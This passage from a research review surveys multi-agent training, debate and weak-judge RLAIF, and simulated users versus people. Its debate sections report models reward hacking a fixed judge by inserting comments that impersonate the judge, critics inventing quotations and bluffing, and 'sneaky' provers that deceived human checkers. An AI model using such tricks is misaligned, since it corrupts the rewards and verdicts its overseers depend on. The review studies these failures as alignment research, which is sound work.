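A model that trains with a fixed partner learns to suit that partner, including its faults. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game in which each player either contributes an unfinished idea or gives its best conventional answer. The idea is less likely to be right immediately, but it can make a near-certain solution possible later. Let C be the immediate reward for contributing, I the reward for answering independently, and S the reward for the joint solution. In the two-turn version, against a partner that contributes with probability π, contributing is the better choice when

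π(S − I) ≥ I − C.

If S = 1, I = 0.6 and C = 0.4, the partner must contribute at least half the time. In longer games, a player tended to avoid contributing if it had learned against a partner that contributed 50% to 70% of the time. Two players that adapted to each other contributed much more often.

In the experiments with language models, two copies of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, trained together on three-turn discussions. Park and colleagues then tested teams of three on a task that the models had not trained on. The two tasks were school mathematics and judging whether one text follows from another.

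| Trained on → tested on | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference → mathematics | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| | Trained | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics → inference | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| | Trained | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The trained models were no better than the untrained one when they answered alone, so they had not simply learned more mathematics or more about inference. They might still have learned to check their own first answers, which requires no partner. Park and colleagues also trained the model to copy the best tenth of the untrained models' discussions, but this did not work as well, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 11 points at both the second and third turns.

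These comparisons show that training a team can help, but most of the evidence for training the members together instead of one at a time still comes from the game. Park and colleagues also trained Phi-3-mini with two different models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B, and report that the mixed teams benefited, though their discussions had only two turns.

Estornell and colleagues alternate between training the critic and training the actor. The critic first learns to help the existing actor, and the actor then learns to use the improved critic. The table shows accuracy after five rounds of discussion for models with no training, one cycle of training, and two cycles.

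| Model | Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.1 / 88.7 / 89.4 | 63.5 / 64.4 / 68.3 | 51.4 / 59.3 / 57.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.8 / 87.7 / 89.3 | 56.2 / 61.0 / 67.2 | 46.2 / 51.9 / 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.9 / 84.0 / 84.5 | 57.8 / 51.0 / 55.5 | 44.9 / 51.3 / 47.5 |

Most of these gains are large, although Gemma-2 got worse on exam questions. But not all of the improvement came from better teamwork. On BoolQ, the trained actor was already more accurate than the comparison models before the critic commented. For Llama-3-8B, training only the critic raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.4%, and training only the actor raised it to 86.7%. These teams were trained and tested on the same kind of question, unlike Park and colleagues' models.

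Before training, the critic mostly agreed with the actor, even when the actor was wrong. Afterwards, it disagreed more often and in more detail.

### Voting and second thoughts

A team of models may do better than one model even without discussion. If several models answer independently and the team takes the most common answer, some of their errors cancel out. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025, cited in Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Flips Are Conformity*) found that a vote on the first answers explains much of the gain credited to debate.

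Hao and colleagues also tested what a model does when it reconsiders alone. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
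| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each copy reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing the others' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full discussion was no more accurate than reconsidering alone and used 57% more tokens. It corrected 107 of the team's decisions but turned another 107 from right to wrong. It did make individual copies more accurate on the disputed questions, at 45.9% compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. A copy that joins a correct majority raises its own score without changing the result of the vote.

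On those disputed questions, the copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, with rates ranging from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. A reward for changing a partner's answer can therefore give a member credit for a change that the partner would have made anyway. Estornell and colleagues' method avoids most of this problem because it compares two replies from the same point in the conversation. If the partner would have changed its answer regardless, both replies get the credit and the difference between them is small.

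Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small benefit from debate in *Who Convinced Whom?*, which tested teams of three copies of one open model. After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was more accurate than a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by 0.5 points, within the margin of error, for Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the vote as matched in compute, but the debate used twelve replies per question and the vote used three. Their other control, in which each copy reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds, is a fairer match.

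Compared with that control, debate made unanimous wrong answers more common by 3.1 to 7.4 points. Batra and colleagues measure the loss of independence with

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the members' correctness. If they make errors independently, ρ is 0 and the team is worth three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, it is worth one. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had initially disagreed, the value was between 1.02 and 1.07 with debate and between 1.70 and 2.10 without it. So when all three members agree after a long debate, their agreement is hardly better evidence than a single answer.

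Both studies used untrained copies of a single model, which have less to teach each other than different models might. Their results give a baseline for trained or mixed teams but do not show that such teams would fail to beat it.

### When the stronger member is outnumbered

In a team of unequal strength, a member with the right answer may be the only one who has it. Hao and colleagues simulated this by showing GPT-4o four peer answers and controlling how many were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% when none were right, 14.0% with one right answer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer therefore helped little when the other three agreed on a wrong answer.

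Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied mixed teams of models on puzzles in which each character always lies, always tells the truth or may do either. When most of the team was wrong about a character, Gemini-2.5-Flash ended up with the right answer 34% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30%. In one of the teams, the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of this difference to weaker models' difficulty in judging arguments. They had another model rate the soundness of each argument. On the hardest puzzles, sound arguments from a GPT-5-mini model led its teammates to the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 93% for sound arguments from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. This gap does not necessarily mean that the stronger model argued less clearly, since its teammates were often the weaker members of the team.

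Discussion still produced large gains in these teams. The share of puzzles solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. But the models worked through each puzzle one character at a time, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 could break ties. There was no control in which the models reconsidered alone in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the partners.

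Hao and colleagues found that asking models to be more independent did not detectably improve accuracy. They tested the instruction on the fifth of answers most likely to follow a peer, where it reduced harmful changes by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1. Like training on resistance alone, the instruction discourages models from following good influence as well as bad.

Information about the partner might help more. Batra and colleagues told models that an argument came from either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models more than the status did. One could therefore tell each model in a team how often its partners have been right. However, the records were invented, and the experiment measured influence rather than team accuracy.

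A partner can also express agreement without being persuaded. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had teams that included GPT-5.6 models discuss 50 political and social opinion questions. When the models were told to be friendly, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% when they were told to be hostile. Yet the models' final answers matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. These questions have no right answer, so the models may have had less reason to change their minds than on trivia. Even so, a reward for persuading a partner should depend on the answer the partner gives afterwards, not on whether it expresses agreement.

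### Testing a team

A fair test compares the team with a vote that uses the same amount of computation. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, full discussion used as much computation as ten single answers, so the equivalent vote would have ten members instead of five. The result may depend on the amount of computation. Qian cites a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which discussion or combining several models' outputs did better than repeated answers from one model at some levels and worse at others.

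Two models cannot form a majority when they disagree, so a more useful comparison than majority voting is the stronger model alone, using the team's whole budget to answer repeatedly or reconsider. On trivia, when the balanced 70B model answered first, it did slightly worse in the team than alone, so a developer interested only in accuracy would have little reason to add the 8B model.

Testing both speaking orders can change the conclusion about whether training helps. On StrategyQA, balanced training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when the 8B model answered first, but raised it by 5.3 points when the 70B model did. An average over the two orders is useful, but the lower score matters more if nobody knows in advance which model is stronger on a given question.

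The mix of strengths also needs to vary in training. Suppose that one model is right 75% of the time and its partner 65%, and that their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the stronger one in

0.75 × 0.35 / (0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.65) ≈ 62%

of cases. A model that always trains with weaker partners can thus earn a fair reward by never changing its answer. With a partner of equal strength, the same habit would be right in only half of these disputes, and with a stronger partner in fewer than half. Training with all three kinds of partner, without telling the model which one it has, would give it more reason to judge the answer itself.

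## Rewarding a stronger model by the judgement of a weaker one

Most of the rewards described so far need an answer key. Without one, a developer can have a language model judge the answers and use its verdicts as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge is often weaker than the model being trained, because the developer has only older models to judge a new one. The method therefore depends on whether a weaker model can correctly judge a stronger one's answers, perhaps with help from other models.

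Suppose a model is asked how many of the numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. It answers 83, adding the 50 numbers divisible by 2 to the 33 divisible by 3. The right answer is 67, because 16 numbers are divisible by both and the solution counts them twice. A judge that sees only this solution has to notice the double counting on its own. In consultancy, one adviser also argues for the answer. It might list the multiples of 3 to prove that there are 33, which is true but makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy. In a debate, a second model argues against the answer. It might point out that the solution counts the number 6 twice, which the judge can easily check even if it would not have noticed the mistake itself.

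In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models by debate. They hoped that a judge could confirm a flaw more easily than find it, and that a strong critic could therefore make up for the judge's weakness.

### Training against a fixed judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. The solver was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it. The team used an answer key only for measurement, except in one comparison run where they trained on it directly.

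In the one-turn format, the solver writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in favor, so six votes earn 0.75. The two-turn format adds a critic, which replies to the solution before the judge votes and earns 1 − r. In the three-turn format, the solver then writes a rebuttal, which earns the same r as the solution. One model plays both solver and critic under different prompts and learns from both roles. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and longer ones lost reward.

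To follow the judge during training, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let A be the number of right answers accepted, R the number of wrong answers rejected, F the number of false accepts and M the number of false rejects. Then

MCC = (A·R − F·M) / √((A + F)(A + M)(R + F)(R + M)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 for one that is always wrong. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right. A lenient judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones is correct 75% of the time, as is a strict judge that accepts 55 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. But their MCCs are 0.19 and 0.47 respectively. MCC can therefore be used to detect when a solver has learned to get nearly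 everything accepted, which the share of correct verdicts can hide.

| Reward | Peak accuracy, held-out problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% | falls while the reward keeps rising | falls steadily |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% | stays about level | stays stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | stays about level | no judge |

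The critic raised peak accuracy by only 2 points, which is 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability of accuracy after the peak more important, and they are probably right, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The debate runs may have been stable partly because they trained more slowly. They used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's solutions. The three runs without a critic differed only in random seed, so they don't show how much a lower learning rate alone would have delayed the decline.

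Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these tricks did not appear, although the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

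Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. This led to reward hacking even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

### A weaker judge and a third turn

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its MCC held up best with three turns, less well with two and worst with one, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of two-turn debate with the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal had made no difference.

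The arguments were often poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. The solver also used capitals and made accusations in its rebuttal. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in the three-turn format than in the other two.

Instructions to be honest did not prevent this. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic earned more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Training on the reward could also override an instruction to give wrong answers, bringing the solver's accuracy back to a similar peak except when the judge was weakened and there was no critic.

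### When bluffing does harm

In a post about the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that, after training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer. They therefore accept that the critic may mislead the judge, as long as the solver learns to answer correctly.

This can work when the judge accepts right answers sufficiently more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the solver gains a − b on average by getting an answer right. Suppose that a bluffing critic lowers a from 90% to 60% and b from 30% to 10%. The judge now rejects many more right answers, but the gain from being right has fallen only from 60 points to 50. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject almost every answer, a and b are both close to zero, and the solver gets hardly more reward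 for a right answer than for a wrong one.

This is consistent with preliminary runs without a word limit. The critic wrote longer and longer replies, which the judge found convincing, and soon won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training to end in judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players. A word limit restrains them, but it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

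Without a critic, the solver may learn a trick that gets wrong answers accepted, which raises b. Such a trick may work on every problem, whereas much of mathematics has to be learned problem by problem. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on a fifth of the data. Accuracy on new problems fell sharply under the answer key, but the ability to persuade the judge carried over much better. A critic limits such tricks if it can expose the error more convincingly than the solver can hide it. This requires a judge that responds to good criticism, and the judge Kenton and colleagues used did so only to a limited extent. Their critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded by the answer key, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

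### When a critic improves the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured the quality of the judge's verdicts without training on them. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test. The judge saw the whole task and the stronger model's answer. In consultancy, the stronger model then defended its answer. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why.

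Their measure, macro-F1, weights right and wrong answers equally. For the verdict "wrong", F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers the judge called wrong that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that the judge called wrong). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for the verdict "right". The solve rates in the table are for each model working alone, and the last column gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate.

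| Stronger model / judge | Task | Solve rates | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

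With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced the rate of false accepts by 7 to 10 points and left false rejects about the same. Fewer false accepts help training because each one rewards the model for a wrong answer.

Judges also did better with a critic than when they saw only the answer. In the successful pairings, critics were better than answer-only judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so it could provide little help.

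The unsuccessful judges also checked less of the work themselves when there was a critic. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Qwen3-4B changed in the same way. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

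A later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition differently, as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The programming results fit this, because the one judge that benefited was also the best at solving the problems. But both puzzle judges benefited despite solving fewer than a third of the puzzles, so the solve rate alone cannot define the minimum.

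### Whether the critic has to learn too

One critique was enough in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, where further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. A developer could therefore save much computation by using only one critique, and even more by using a critic that needs no training.

To test an untrained critic, the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then selected the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further benefit. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

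Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, training the solver against a fixed critic worked no better than training it without one, and they call training the two together essential. The results may differ because selection can only choose among solutions that the untrained model already writes. Training can teach the solver a new trick that it uses in every solution, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to that trick. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that stronger optimization might reveal a benefit from a better critic. Its main tests also covered only 28 questions.

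### Earlier debates about short stories

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They optimized the debaters' arguments to persuade the judge, without training the debaters themselves. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report that the judge in that study did better with a debate than with one adviser, and that the advantage grew with the debaters' ability. The trend was unclear for the strongest debaters, which were at the level of GPT-4. The comparison also favored debate somewhat, because the judge agreed with the strongest advisers over 90% of the time.

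Arnesen and colleagues then trained the debaters. Two copies of Llama-3-8B defended rival answers, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts to make it less gullible. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side and played the debate to the end from both. A speech's reward r was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Their version also uses the size of the difference, and trains the model to prefer speech 1 to speech 2 with probability

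σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)), with γ = 7.

Rewards of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 80%, while 0.61 and 0.60 give 52%, so near-ties have little influence.

The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this stage, although the reward did not depend on which answer was right. Training an adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The adviser defended the right answer only half of the time, because Arnesen and colleagues assigned it an answer. This makes consultancy look worse than it would in Elasky and colleagues' version, where the model defends its own answer.

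Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one adviser, 75% with two advisers who argued for different answers but never saw each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other added little.

Opposition still seems to have affected what the models learned. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while advisers quoted 70% less, although that figure varied widely. Arnesen and colleagues also tried an untrained GPT-4o as judge. Debaters' win rates with this judge and the original one had a correlation of 0.98. For advisers the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit one judge.

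### Solutions that a small verifier can check

A developer can also train the solver to make its work easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They prompted one large model to act in two roles, a helpful one rewarded for correct solutions and a sneaky one rewarded for incorrect solutions. In both roles, the reward is larger if a much smaller model, the verifier, gives the solution a high score. Training alternates between the two models. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, including the sneaky role's solutions from earlier rounds, and the solver then trains against the improved verifier.

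This procedure is meant to produce solutions that people can check, but it needs an answer key and so cannot replace one. Kirchner and colleagues tested it with hired checkers, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When the model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the checkers became slower and less accurate. When the model was also trained to make its solutions checkable, the checkers became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which solved far fewer problems.

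The helpful solver's answers became more legible, but it remained less accurate than the model trained only on right answers. The training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people, as the checkers caught fewer of the errors in the sneaky solutions over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Solutions that convinced the small verifier thus also tended to convince people, and this held for correct and incorrect solutions alike.

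### How large a gap the evidence covers

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge could solve two-thirds of the problems and the solver ended up solving about three-quarters, a modest difference. Elasky and colleagues tested pairings with gaps in solve rate from 8.5 to 50 points, but measured only the quality of verdicts. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the judge was the more capable model, and the debaters' only advantage was that they could read the story.

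In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, checkability training behaved similarly when the verifier was pretrained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the solver. They suspect that a solver of similar size can predict the verifier's mistakes too easily, though they cannot rule out poorly chosen training settings. Their verifiers had learned from an answer key, so these ratios may not apply to an untrained judge.

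Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in strength, but in all four games the success rate fell as the stronger model improved.

The judge and the stronger model also came from the same family in all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings and in the DeepMind experiment. They may share blind spots that a person wouldn't have, or understand each other's explanations more easily than a person would.

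All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. For tasks without an answer key, such as judging an essay or a research plan, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and treating the judgements of a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as the correct answers.

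## How simulated partners behave differently from people

Whether behavior learned from a simulated partner also works on people depends on how closely the partner's reactions match theirs. Several studies have compared the reactions of people and language models by putting both in the same role. None of them trained a model on the recorded reactions, so any claim about what a model would learn from each difference is an inference.

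### Trusting an answer

In 2025, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues published Rel-A.I., a study of when people rely on an AI system's answer. Fifty participants saw questions on mathematics, algebra, philosophy, religion and law, each with only the opening words of an answer, which sounded strongly, moderately or weakly confident. Participants chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves.

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) put the same 90 questions to language models, with answers that opened with phrases such as "I'm certain it's", "I think it's" and "I'm not sure it's". The smaller models chose repeatedly whether to rely on each answer. For the larger models, Wang and Hu used the probabilities the model gave two lettered options, averaged over both orders of the options. The table shows the share of college mathematics answers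 relied on, followed by two measures over all 15 combinations of subject and wording.

| Who decides | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Average gap from people | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% | | |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% | 3.3% | 0% | 38.3 points | 0.61 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 94.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 37.8 | 0.55 |
| Mistral Small | 43.2% | 35.0% | 13.5% | 22.5 | 0.84 |
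| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 48.8% | 0.9% | 30.9 | 0.87 |

Mistral-7B looked up almost everything, and Phi-3.5-mini relied on almost everything. With the standard prompts, Mistral Small came closest to people's behavior, but its gap of 22.5 points was still large. No other model did better than ignoring the wording and always predicting people's overall average, which would have been off by 27.2 points. Describing different kinds of user in the prompt reduced Phi-3.5-mini's gap to 20.0 points but made its differences between subjects less like people's.

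A speaker trained with Phi as its listener could learn that moderate confidence is as convincing as certainty. Averaged over the five subjects, Phi relied on 93% of both strongly and moderately worded answers, whereas people relied on 87% and 54% respectively. If the listener were Mistral-7B, the speaker could learn that hardly any wording is convincing enough.

The study is limited by its human data, a single table of 15 rates without the individual choices. Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which questions went with which wording. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters and was compressed. They disclose that AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the manuscript. These limits could not plausibly explain the 80-point gap for Mistral-7B, but they make small differences between the models hard to interpret.

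### Order and level

A simulated listener can be wrong about how often people trust answers and still rank the answers as people do. Suppose people give a reply confidence c and the listener gives it f(c), where f always rises with c. The listener's confidence may be far too high or too low, but it puts the replies in the same order. AUROC is therefore the same for both sets of scores, and so is the set of replies above the median, which are the ones LACIE's listener accepts.

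The table shows why a median threshold is safer than a fixed one. If the reliance rates were a listener's probabilities and the threshold were 0.5, Phi would accept all 15 combinations of subject and wording, and Mistral-7B would accept none. With a listener that accepts everything, LACIE's ranking would produce only pairs that place a right answer above a wrong one, so the wording would have no effect. A listener that rejects everything would be worse, because LACIE ranks a rejected wrong answer above a rejected right one, so every pair would favor the wrong answer. If the threshold were set at each listener's median, both would accept about half of the replies.

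The larger models matched the order of the human rates better than the rates themselves. Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-72B both relied most on strong wording and least on weak wording in all five subjects, so a speaker could learn from them which phrases sound surer, even though their rates are wrong. But the high rank correlations with human rates come mostly from differences between wordings. Replacing each human rate with the average for its wording across all subjects gives a rank correlation of 0.94, higher than any model's.

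The simulated differences between subjects were much less accurate. Qwen2.5-72B relied on 1.8% of strongly worded law answers, compared with 83.3% for people, and on 48.8% of moderately worded mathematics answers, compared with 58.5% for people. If each reply were compared with a single median for all subjects, this listener would reject every law answer, however sure it sounded. A speaker could then learn to hedge about law in general. Comparing each reply with others on the same subject or question would avoid this.

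The level of reliance matters when the reward depends on the listener's probability, as it would under a proper scoring rule. Suppose that a speaker can choose only between the three wordings, and that the reliance rates equal the confidence each wording produces in the listener. Mistral Small's averages over the five subjects are 43% for strong wording and 33% for moderate wording. The Brier score favors the wording whose confidence is closest to the true chance of being right. A speaker trained with Mistral Small as the listener would therefore learn to sound certain whenever that chance exceeded the midpoint, 38%, even if the answer was more likely wrong than right. With people as listeners, the midpoint would be about 70%.

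### Talking to an assistant

A simulated partner can differ from a person in more ways in a conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. They then gave the same role to 31 language models. The customer-service agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", a name and postcode, and later could not say which order it was. GPT-4o, in the same role, replied in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and specified the refund method. The conversation took eight turns with the person and three with GPT-4o.

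The table compares people's turns with GPT-4o's over all tasks. The last column is inference.

| Share of customer's turns | People | GPT-4o | What an assistant could learn from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | to rely on complete answers, and not to work with fragments |
| Polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% | that customers stay courteous whatever the assistant does |
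| Expressions of doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% | to ignore doubt, because it often means nothing |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | to let the customer find a way around a problem |

People also used more accusatory language. An assistant that never meets an annoyed customer has no reason to learn what annoys one.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%, and fewer with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or other people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the four models' trouble following the task instructions, rather than to greater realism. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

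Stronger models were not reliably better at playing the customer. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behavior, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Models also rated the conversations more favorably than people did. On a three-step scale for whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 steps higher than people's. On a five-step scale for willingness to use the agent again, its ratings were 0.83 steps higher. But it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task.

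If a simulator overrated every reply by the same amount, it would do little harm in preference training, because the better reply would still get the higher rating. The ratings become less useful when the simulator rates everything highly, because good and bad replies then get similar ratings. An assistant trained on GPT-5.1's ratings might get little credit for sounding less robotic, because GPT-5.1 already rated it as fairly human.

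Replacing the ratings with τ-bench's automatic check would not bring the reward much closer to people's opinions. The check compares the final state of the database with the expected one. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

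The human conversations in this comparison were also somewhat artificial. Participants acted out a customer's problem instead of solving their own, and all lived in the United States. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that passed GPT-5's screening for good role-playing and careful survey answers. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that an author had judged acceptable. If it tended to reject terse or careless participants, the real difference between people and simulators is larger than reported. The measures of tone count words and phrases, so they cannot show whether a frustrated remark followed a mistake by the agent.

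### Task difficulty and dialect

A simulator can give the right average result while being wrong about most tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were set by how many times out of five, from zero to five, GPT-4o succeeded as the agent with GPT-4o as the customer, so the average success rate with the simulated customer was 50% by design. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, with about 40 people in most groups.

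With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average. But at a given level of difficulty, the human and simulated rates differed by 15.1 points on average. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

Part of the difference on the hardest tasks may come from chance. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five attempts, in which case the task would count as impossible. The agent's average success rate on that task with people would then be above 0% even if the simulator were perfect. Chance matters less for tasks of medium difficulty, where the simulated customer made the agent look better than it was.

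The errors also varied between groups of people. The table gives the agent's success rate and the average gap from the simulated rate for American speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Success rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
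| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

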